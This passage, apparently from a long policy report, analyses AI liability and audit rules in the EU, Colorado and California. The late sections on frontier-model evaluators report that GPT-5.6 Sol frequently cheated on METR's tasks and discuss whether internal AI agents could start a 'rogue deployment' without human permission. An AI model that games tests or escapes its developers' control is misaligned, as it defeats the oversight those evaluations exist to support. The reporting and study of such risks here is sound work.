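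The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories write a framework for managing severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI. The framework must describe who in the company holds four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It also gives companies a checklist, on the ground that this part of the code most needs clarifying.

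This division of work resembles Thompson's remedy of adding more people with precise duties. If the same executive decided to release a model and assured the board that it was safe, the framework would show the conflict. But the public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The framework also applies only within the company and doesn't assign anyone to check what happens when the bank combines the model with a parser, a guardrail and a cut-off score.

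Outside certifiers that want to assess AI products must also file an application, to become notified bodies. The amendments introduced codes for the kinds of AI a certifier is competent to examine, including agents. Certifiers that already assess medical devices and similar products can examine the AI in them, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A designation shows that a government considers the certifier competent, but provides no evidence about any particular product.

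### Who compensates the person harmed

The AI Act gives an injured person no right to damages. Fines imposed by the Commission go into the EU budget. A person affected by a high-risk system will be able to complain to a regulator and ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision about them, which may help them sue under another law.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a case the directive would make easier. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did.

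The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even without proof that they were at fault, and expressly treats software as a product. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

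Suppose a hospital in Lyon offers patients a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The chatbot's manufacturer has built in another firm's guardrail to block dangerous doses. The guardrail fails to block one, and a patient suffers kidney damage. She could claim from the chatbot's manufacturer, or from the guardrail's maker if the guardrail was defective and caused the harm. If both are liable, she can collect the full amount from either. If the contract between the two firms caps liability at twelve months' fees, the cap doesn't reduce what she receives, because the directive bars companies from limiting their liability to the injured person by contract. The cap can still determine how the firms divide the compensation between them.

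The directive also deals with the problem that defeated many of the American patients in Mello and Guha's cases. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help a patient win damages, unless the system was old enough to be exempt.

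Auditors and certifiers are harder to hold liable than guardrail vendors, because the directive covers products and an audit is a service. The directive therefore doesn't make a careless auditor liable for a bad opinion. As the PIP cases showed, national law decides whether a notified body has to pay damages.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that come onto the market after that date. Because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, a patient in a country that misses the deadline can't sue a manufacturer directly under it. She would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Older products remain under the previous rules, which are based on a 1985 directive.

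None of this compensates the rejected applicant in Frankfurt, because the directive does not count discrimination as damage. Her claim is against the bank under equality law. EU law protects outside applicants from indirect age discrimination, while some American courts have held that American law does not. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the bank has to disprove it, but those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a claim by Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company had twice refused to interview. It held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or why, but that the company's refusal to disclose anything could count against it in court.

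Data protection law might let her claim against the developer as well. In 2023 the same court held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score on which a lender relied heavily. The GDPR restricts such decisions and allows people to claim compensation for breaches. If judges apply the court's reasoning to hiring scores, the developer could be liable alongside the bank. The developer would probably argue that it only processes data on the bank's instructions, whereas the credit agency produced scores on its own account. A claim against the seller of the bias monitor would be harder, since it never scored her.

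## Colorado's AI law: from a duty of care to divided fault

In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, but it was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block it, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The 2024 act would have required companies to take care that their AI did not discriminate, whereas the 2026 act mainly requires them to tell people about the technology and sets rules for dividing liability when a court finds discrimination.

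### What the new act leaves out

Suppose the bank also hires in Denver. Under the 2024 act, the bank and the developer of its screening model would both have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination. The bank would also have needed a risk-management programme and, at least once a year, an impact assessment, which is a written review of the model's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination. If the bank had both and the attorney general sued it, the court would have presumed that the bank had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The bank could have hired an oversight vendor to write the assessment, which could then have become part of its defence.

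The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes among the things the replacement omits.

| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination | None |
| Impact assessment | By the deployer, at least once a year | None |
| Legal value of complying | A presumption of reasonable care | No defence to breaking any other law |
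| Dividing liability | No rule | By relative fault between developers and deployers |
| Right to sue under the act itself | None | None, but the act affects suits under discrimination law |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences a decision about someone's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The developer must tell the bank the model's purpose, its known harmful uses, the categories of data it was trained on, its known limitations, and how to monitor it. The developer must also report important updates "within a reasonable time". That is more than the seller of the email guardrail could expect from its model supplier, though the notice may arrive after the update.

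The bank must tell applicants that it uses the technology. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the model's role in it. The applicant can then correct wrong facts and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The bank must keep its compliance records for three years. A bank that changes oversight vendors would have to export those records first.

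None of these duties requires anyone to find out whether the model disadvantages older applicants. A developer that has never tested for age bias has no known limitation to disclose. Under the 2024 act, the same developer would have had trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable care.

Colorado's repeal of the legal duty to test lets companies choose whether to look for discrimination. One argument for the repeal is that the yearly assessments might have become paperwork that replaced the protection it was supposed to prove, as Waldman's work on privacy officers showed can easily happen. Another is that a bank that has to pay for discrimination has a reason to look for it even without a statutory duty. But the bank also has a reason not to look, since a poor test result, like a poor New York audit, could help the people who sue it.

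### A use policy that can take a chatbot outside the law

The 2026 act excludes a chatbot that gives people information, recommendations or answers if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a decision the act covers, and if it comes with an acceptable-use policy that prohibits using its output in such decisions. Such a policy ordinarily matters only to the seller and the customer, but in Colorado it can help determine whether a rejected applicant has a right to an explanation.

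Say the bank gives its staff a general-purpose chatbot whose policy bans using it for hiring decisions. A recruiter pastes in ten résumés anyway and asks which candidates to reject. The act's exclusion applies only if the chatbot was not "intended by a person" for such a decision, and the recruiter is a person who intended that use. On a literal reading, the exclusion does not apply, and the bank owes the applicants a notice, an explanation and a chance of human review.

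The bank could reply that this reading leaves the exclusion with almost no effect, since the act covers technology only when somebody uses it in a decision. On the bank's reading, "a person" would mean the companies that sell or set up the chatbot. Discrimination law would still protect the applicants, but they would lose their rights under the act because of a policy that the recruiter ignored. A court would have to choose between an exclusion with almost no effect and one that rewards the bank for breaking the seller's rules.

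The policy has to prohibit the use outright. AWS and Microsoft only set conditions on such uses, so a chatbot that comes with their terms alone would not qualify. This gives sellers a reason to replace useful conditions with a flat prohibition that they may never enforce. The act does prevent a seller from advertising a chatbot for use in hiring while banning that use in the small print, much as the European Commission's draft guidelines do.

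### Is the seller of a bias monitor a developer?

Under the act, a developer is anyone who makes or sells covered technology, or makes a component designed or marketed to be part of it. Covered technology must produce output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The bank's monitor compares groups and does not score individuals, so its seller is probably not a developer if the bank buys it separately.

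Whether a monitor's supplier counts as a developer depends on the design. If the screening model's developer builds the monitor into its own product, the monitor becomes a component, and its maker may be a developer too. If the monitor reorders the shortlist until the women's impact ratio reaches 0.80, its seller is almost certainly a developer, because the monitor affects which individuals advance.

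Under the act, a seller that is not a developer does not owe the bank documents or notice of updates. The act also divides fault only "among deployers and developers". In the earlier example of a $100,000 award, the monitor's seller bore 20 percent of the fault. A Colorado court that followed this provision alone would divide the full $100,000 between the bank and the model's developer. Like the EU, Colorado has written duties for the firms that build and use decision software and almost none for the firms that sell checks on it.

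The law also exempts the maker of a component from being treated as a developer if another company builds the component into covered technology without the maker's "actual knowledge". This is fair to a programmer whose date-reading library ends up in a hiring product, but it also protects the maker of a résumé parser that sells through resellers and never asks where its software goes. A competitor that checks its customers takes on the duties the first company avoids. Under Thompson's test for ignorance, both companies would be responsible, because anyone who sells a résumé parser can expect it to end up in hiring software.

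The act doesn't specify how much the maker has to know. Knowing that hiring platforms in general use the parser may be enough, or the maker may have to know about the particular product. A company that wants the maker to be covered can remove the doubt by telling the maker in writing before building the parser into its product.

### When the party with most of the fault can't pay

Section 1707 of the act begins by stating that developers and deployers may be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws for decisions that covered technology has materially influenced. Derek Mobley could proceed against Workday only after a federal judge accepted that it could be an employer's agent. If Colorado's courts read section 1707 as naming developers as possible defendants, applicants there could sue a developer without arguing that it was an agent. A developer would answer that the act creates no new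 right to sue, so applicants must still show that the older discrimination laws apply to it.

The court must then divide fault between the companies. Suppose a group of rejected applicants wins $500,000. The court assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer, which trained its model on biased records, and 40 percent to the bank, which set a harsh cut-off and ignored complaints. The developer is insolvent and can pay nothing.

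The act does not create joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". The value of the applicants' award depends on that exception:

| Existing law | The bank pays | The applicants receive | Who loses the other $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't permit joint liability | $200,000 | $200,000 | The applicants |
| Permits joint liability | $500,000 | $500,000 | The bank |

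If the developer's remaining assets covered ten cents of every dollar it owed, they would yield $30,000. Without joint liability, the applicants would receive that money and end up with $230,000. With joint liability, the bank would receive it, reducing its loss to $470,000.

Colorado abolished joint liability for most injury claims in 1986, which favours the bank. But a discrimination claim rests on a different statute, and an employer can be liable for its own hiring process no matter who wrote the software. The new act also states that it does not reduce any existing right or remedy. The applicants could argue that the bank owes the full $500,000 because it rejected them, and that the 60/40 split only determines how the two companies divide that sum between themselves. That seems the better argument for any claim the bank would have faced without the new act, though the bank could point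 out that the section's title includes the words "no joint and several liability".

The applicants would be in a weaker position if the bank were the party that was insolvent and 60 percent at fault. The developer is liable "only to the extent that" the bank used the model as intended and the model materially influenced the decision. Because of that wording, it is hard to make the developer pay the bank's share, so the applicants might recover only the developer's $200,000.

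A developer owes nothing under this section for a use that it did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or contract for. This clearly covers a bank that uses an interview-scheduling model to reject applicants. Other cases are harder because the test is whether the deployer used the technology in an intended "manner". If the developer's use policy requires a recruiter to review each rejection properly, but the bank's recruiter approves 400 an hour, the developer could argue that unreviewed rejection was never an intended manner of use and that the bank therefore bears all the liability. If courts accept this, a developer could escape its share of liability by writing conditions that it knows busy customers will break. The applicants' best response would be that the developer itself configured a button for approving rejections in bulk.

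### Indemnities the act makes void

The 2026 act voids contract terms that indemnify a developer or deployer against liability for discrimination resulting from its own acts or omissions.

Suppose instead that the developer in the last example is solvent, and its contract requires the bank to cover any claim against the developer. The developer can't use that clause to recover its $300,000. The bank couldn't recover its own $200,000 either if the developer had promised to cover the bank. But if joint liability had forced the bank to pay the full $500,000, it could still collect the developer's $300,000 under an indemnity, because that loss came from the developer's conduct. The act voids "the provision", so a clause that covers both amounts might be entirely void, and careful lawyers will write a separate clause for each.

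Under an exception for unintended uses, a developer that has given the bank the required documents can keep an indemnity against claims arising from the bank's unintended use of the model. Section 1707 already protects the developer from liability for such uses, so the exception mainly lets it recover the cost of defending itself. A developer that never sent the documents loses the indemnity but, on the wording of the act, keeps its protection from liability. Making both depend on the documents would have been more consistent.

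The ban has drawbacks. A small landlord who buys tenant-screening software may understand little about it and would gladly pay more for a vendor that covers every claim. Colorado prohibits part of that deal so that each company pays for its own conduct. The landlord and the vendor can still buy insurance, if they can find a policy that doesn't exclude AI.

It is also unclear whether a developer can cap its liability. The act leaves other commercial terms alone, so a clause limiting what the developer owes to twelve months' fees looks valid. But the ban also covers any clause that "has the effect" of holding a company harmless. If the bank has paid the developer's $300,000 share and can recover only $20,000 under a cap, the developer has avoided 93 percent of a loss it caused, and the bank would have a decent argument that the cap is void. This argument probably does not apply to the monitor's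 seller, since the ban concerns the liability of developers and deployers.

### A Colorado hospital with software the FDA doesn't regulate

Suppose a hospital in Pueblo uses software that recommends which patients with chronic pain should see a specialist. It shows doctors its reasons and sources, so it meets the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a medical device. It also recommends a specialist less often for Black patients than for white patients with the same symptoms, and the doctors usually follow its recommendations.

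Section 1708 exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, including nearly all hospitals, from most of the act. The same exemption covers their "business associates", the firms that handle patient data for them.

| Part of the act | Does it apply to the referral software? |
|---|---|
| Developer's documents and update notices (1702) | No, if the developer is a business associate |
| Three years of records (1703) | No |
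| Notice and explanation to the patient (1704) | No, only a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technologies |
| Correction of data and human review (1705) | No |
| Enforcement by the attorney general (1706) | No |
| Liability for discrimination, division of fault, void indemnities (1707) | Yes |

If the hospital used the software to decide who qualifies for discounted care, it would have to tell patients what role the software played and how to ask for a correction or a review. If it used AI to hire nurses, it would have the same duties as any other employer. The exemption covers only health-care providers operating from within the state, so a clinic that treats Coloradans by video from Texas is not exempt.

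A patient who discovers the pattern can still sue for discrimination, and section 1707 would divide fault between the hospital and the developer. A hold-harmless clause that made the hospital bear the developer's share would be void. The same clause would remain valid if the software had missed tumours in patients of every race, because the section covers only discrimination. Those patients' families would have to rely on malpractice and product liability law.

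Section 1701, which defines "developer" and "deployer", is among the sections that don't apply to hospitals, although section 1707 uses both words. A defendant might argue that the liability rules therefore don't apply to it. A court would probably reject this, since that reading would make it pointless to keep section 1707 in force for hospitals. FDA-regulated devices are likewise exempt from the notice and document requirements but not from liability for discrimination.

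The patient still has a legal claim, but she has lost most of the information she would need to discover it, because the general notice does not have to name the referral software or explain its part in her care.

### xAI's lawsuit and the suspended enforcement

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court in April 2026. It argued that the 2024 act violated its freedom of speech by pressing it to change the answers its models give. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. It objected that the act required companies to guard against unequal outcomes while exempting efforts to increase diversity, and argued that this denied people equal protection of the law. The parties then agreed to put the case on hold, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the act in the meantime.

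That agreement still had a practical effect after the legislature acted. The 2024 duties were due to start on 30 June 2026, and the new act replaces them only from 1 January 2027, which left six months in which the old duties could have applied.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended, but companies would be unwise to rely on this after New Year. xAI's lawsuit attacked a duty to prevent discrimination that the new act doesn't contain, so the company would need new arguments, perhaps against the required disclosures. On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the date compliance begins. Davis Polk says the start depends on the attorney general finishing his rules in time, but the clause that sets the date contains no such condition.

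### The attorney general's draft rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and applicants' rights by 1 January. His department published a draft on 11 August, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The rules were still not final at the time of the hearing.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) introduces the "midstream developer", a company that builds another firm's covered technology into its own product and passes the product on. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) notes that this role does not appear in the statute. A midstream developer must make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documents and must give them to its customers. The aim is to make information flow between the parties, according to the department's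 *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026).

This would let the bank see one step further along its supply chain. If its screening model depends on another firm's ranking engine, the bank would receive the engine's documents too. But a parser maker that doesn't know where its product went is not a developer and has no documents to write, so the chain of documents stops there.

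The August draft rules for developers also never mention testing, although the department's statement of purpose lists it among the things developers would have to disclose. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asks whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, or state that they did none. Such a rule would cost little and would partly replace the lost impact assessments. A developer that had to write "we have not tested this product for age bias" would soon face questions from its customers.

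The notice raises another question the statute leaves open, which is who the deployer is when a vendor runs the technology for its customer. A staffing agency might screen applicants with its own software and send an employer five names. The employer makes the decision, but the rejected applicants have dealt only with the agency. Unless the rules settle this, the agency and the employer could each expect the other to send the explanations.

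The dispute over data sources is about how much a buyer must know about its suppliers. The August draft requires the bank, if an applicant asks, to name every source of the personal data the model used, including the original source behind any data broker. Crenshaw (2026) writes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft goes further and presumes that a deployer knows the sources its vendors use on its behalf. Under that presumption, a bank could no longer answer that only the vendor knows the sources.

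Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, calls this infeasible for companies with many suppliers and wants deployers to disclose only categories, such as "public records". He argues that the statute's word "categories" would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. But the statute lists "sources" separately, and that word would be unnecessary if categories were enough, so his argument works at least as well in reverse. The Chamber could make a stronger argument from the same sentence of the statute, which requires deployers to disclose this information only as far as the developer has supplied it. That limit is hard to reconcile with a presumption that the deployer already has the information.

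The presumption has much to recommend it as policy because it would push back the "accountability horizon" that Cobbe and colleagues described. A bank that had to name its vendors' sources would require the vendors, by contract, to disclose them. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns companies that the rules create more operational work than the statutes suggest. A large bank can tolerate that work, but a firm with 40 applicants a year has little power to make a big vendor answer. The rules could reasonably excuse the small firm if it asked and the vendor refused.

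### How much influence counts

The act applies only if the technology's output is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The August notice offered two tests for whether a factor is minor. Under the stricter test, a factor is minor only if its effect is trivial. Under the more lenient one, it may be minor if independent factors played a significantly larger role. Crenshaw reports that the October draft adopted the more lenient test.

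In the New York example, the bank could avoid the city's audit law by giving equal weight to the model's score, a skills test and work history. Colorado's strict test would still cover the model, because a third of the decision is not trifling. Under the lenient test, the bank could argue that the other two factors together count for twice as much as the score, and that it owes applicants nothing. The August draft suggests otherwise, since in one of its examples an employer explains a rejection based partly on an equally weighted score.

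Under both tests, a model's output about an applicant is presumed influential if the person who decides has seen it and the decision agrees with it, unless the company shows otherwise. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the bank can rebut the presumption with evidence of a real review, which only the bank has. Without the presumption, an investigator would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking.

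The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), by contrast, criticised the draft as too easy on deployers. At the October hearing, its lawyer Kara Williams warned that many of the rules would let them "continue to avoid responsibility". The lenient test supports that concern, although other parts of the draft are demanding. Under the August version, a deployer would break the law if it couldn't explain how the technology influenced a decision, so it would be risky to buy a model whose decisions can't be explained.

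The October draft would also entitle applicants to see their own final scores. The Chamber wants to limit disclosure to the kinds of data behind the score, because people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model works. One applicant learns very little about a model from one score. The 58-year-old could at least see whether the software had marked her down, though she would still need younger applicants' scores to show that age was the reason. The draft allows the bank to publish overall statistics but doesn't require it to.

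### Two days a week to enforce it

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to keep records and provide documents, notices and reviews, and an applicant who never received an explanation gets no compensation for that. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time position. That is two days of work a week to oversee employers, landlords, lenders, schools and their software suppliers across the state. The department can also assign existing staff, but it will probably depend on complaints, as New York City's department did.

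Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other industry groups still objected at the October hearing to the short timetable and to possible conflicts with existing laws. Weiser's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw replies that the promise is not binding, and asks for a twelve-month grace period or a written policy in the rules. His concern is reasonable, because Weiser reaches his term limit in January and the next attorney general need not keep the promise. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought against developers and deployers, and how many companies failed to correct a violation in time.

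## Outside evaluators of frontier models and California's auditor laws

Colorado's law concerns software that helps make decisions about individual people. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, raise a different worry, that one could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. Outside organisations test some of these models, usually by agreement with their developers. California requires large developers to publish their own account of such risks, and in September 2026 it passed two laws about the people who audit AI. None of these laws requires a developer to hire an auditor.

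### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (METR, 2026). METR is the non-profit whose SOC 2 report covered its security but not the quality of its evaluations. OpenAI let METR send tasks to the final version of the model and to what METR calls a "railfree" version. It also showed METR the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. METR lists what OpenAI gave it but does not say how long it had that access.

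METR's main test estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. If METR discarded those attempts, it was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement, the highest in OpenAI's risk framework. It based that conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

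OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on Sol and two smaller models, makes stronger claims than METR's post. It states that none of the three models reaches even "High", the level below Critical, for self-improvement, and that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks from the models' abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. METR's post supports only the weaker claim about self-improvement, for one of the three models, and includes no verdict on biological weapons. OpenAI alone decided that the models were safe enough to release. The US government had asked it to begin with a limited preview for trusted partners, but that request did not certify the models.

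METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". There is little reason to doubt that METR believes what it published, but when a company has a right of approval, readers can't tell whether it blocked a less welcome conclusion about another model.

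### A conclusion METR accepts and evidence it doesn't

An evaluator can also review a developer's argument instead of testing the model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how its models were used. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

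METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. That is reassuring about the model, but less so about the decision to release it, since Anthropic didn't have this evidence at the time.

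The review reaches separate conclusions about the risk and the argument, and a company could quote only the first without saying anything false. The public can't repeat the review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review. Anthropic's report had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. For an earlier review, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model.

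### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines companies rather than single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against countermeasures.

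The companies had no right to approve this report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement. They could still withhold or anonymise their non-public information. Until a company had approved the use of that information, it could also leave without the public being told. The published report could therefore look the same if a fifth company had joined, read METR's private report on it and left.

METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It takes no payment for these evaluations, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it can still depend on the companies, which give it access and free use of their models.

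| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's section on automated research | Four-company report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR examined | One model | The case for low risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Internal use of AI over one month |
| What the company could hold back | Conclusions that depended on non-public information | Evidence it had not published | Non-public information, or its whole participation |
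| What METR does not offer | Formal oversight | Support for Anthropic's argument as written | Robust accountability |
| Who decided on release | OpenAI | Anthropic | Outside the report's scope |

Government testers can lose access too. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, although it gave access to similar American organisations. The institute had never before been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Earlier in the year, it had tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage safety research. A snapshot is a saved copy from a model's development, so the result applies to the released model only if the two behave alike. Anthropic made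 the overall judgement on Mythos Preview itself. It wrote that the model appeared to be its best-aligned so far, and disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security.

### What developers must publish under SB 53

California's SB 53 gives the public some information that doesn't depend on an evaluator's contract. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, carries the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

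A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. If none did, it can apparently say so and still comply. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

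The act doesn't require an executive to sign any of these documents or an outsider to check them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an earlier version would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer would almost certainly not violate the ban, since it was one answer among several kinds of evidence. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. People injured by a model receive none of that money and have to rely on ordinary liability law, which the act leaves in place.

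A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework. But the developer writes that framework, much as a software vendor chooses the commitments that its SOC 2 auditor will examine. A company can be fined for skipping a test if it promised to test every model for help with biological weapons, but it will be much harder to catch if it promised only to test "as appropriate."

Employees can reveal information missing from the documents. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues with power to act. It doesn't list outside evaluators among those recipients, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would need other legal protection.

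### Who can become an independent verification organization

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an AI auditor as an "independent verification organization" (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Companies, partnerships, universities, non-profits and individuals can apply. They must submit their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use.

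The agency will write the detailed criteria, but the law lists what it should consider. An IVO should have enough technical expertise on staff and manage its conflicts of interest. It may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but its fee may not depend on the result. It should also reach its conclusions free from the assessed company's control. An agency that took this last point seriously would have trouble accepting a contract like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions, and would find the four-company agreement a better fit.

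The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, which must take into account material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports and disclosures. SB 813 sets no fine for such misrepresentations. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency on standards.

Using an IVO is voluntary, and designation doesn't mean the state endorses any model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, expects the laws to be a first step towards more required audits, according to CIO Dive's report on the signing. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

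### What the registry of auditors requires

AB 1405 is stricter, but its duties fall on auditors. From 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. If OpenAI paid someone to check whether it followed its SB 53 framework, that person would have to register. METR probably wouldn't have to register for its test of Sol, because the test measured what a model can do, not whether a company complies with the law. The seller of the bank's bias monitor could argue that it doesn't have to register either, because it sells software, not audits.

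To register, an auditor must pay a fee, list the California laws it audits under, describe its services in up to 500 words and submit its standard procedure. The procedure must include the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law doesn't require an examination, so registration lists auditors publicly without testing their competence. However, auditors must assign staff who are collectively competent for each job.

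The audited company receives a report that covers the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements, but this statement doesn't certify that the AI is safe.

An auditor may not:

- take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count by itself;
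- audit a system, control or assessment that it materially designed, built or operated;
- assign someone who held a responsible job in the audited area within the past 12 months;
- let its staff look for work with the client during the audit.

An earlier version of the bill also prohibited auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law has no such waiting period.

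Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on independence and report contents by following their professional standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. In the Delve affair, accountancy boards had little power over the platform because it wasn't an accounting firm. California's ban on *offering or selling* an unregistered audit could apply to a platform that includes an AI audit in its package. The ban on auditing one's own work would stop a registered platform from judging controls it had built.

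Enforcement is weaker. The agency may investigate complaints about registered auditors, remove offenders from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. These powers have little effect on a firm that never registered, and AB 1405 sets no penalty for failing to register, though the attorney general could probably sue such a firm under the state's general law against unlawful business practices. AB 1405 also doesn't specify whether a client, or a person harmed by an AI that an auditor carelessly passed, can recover money from the auditor, so that will depend on contracts and ordinary negligence law.

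The three dates are far apart:

| Date | What starts | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect | The state agency |
| By 1 January 2028 | The agency sets the application rules and criteria for IVOs | The agency, and auditors who choose to apply |
| 1 January 2029 | Unregistered covered audits become illegal | Auditors, but no developer has to hire one |

The first date comes from *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author. An IVO's first annual report is due no earlier than a year after its designation, so the public may not see one until 2029.

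### What became of the certification defence

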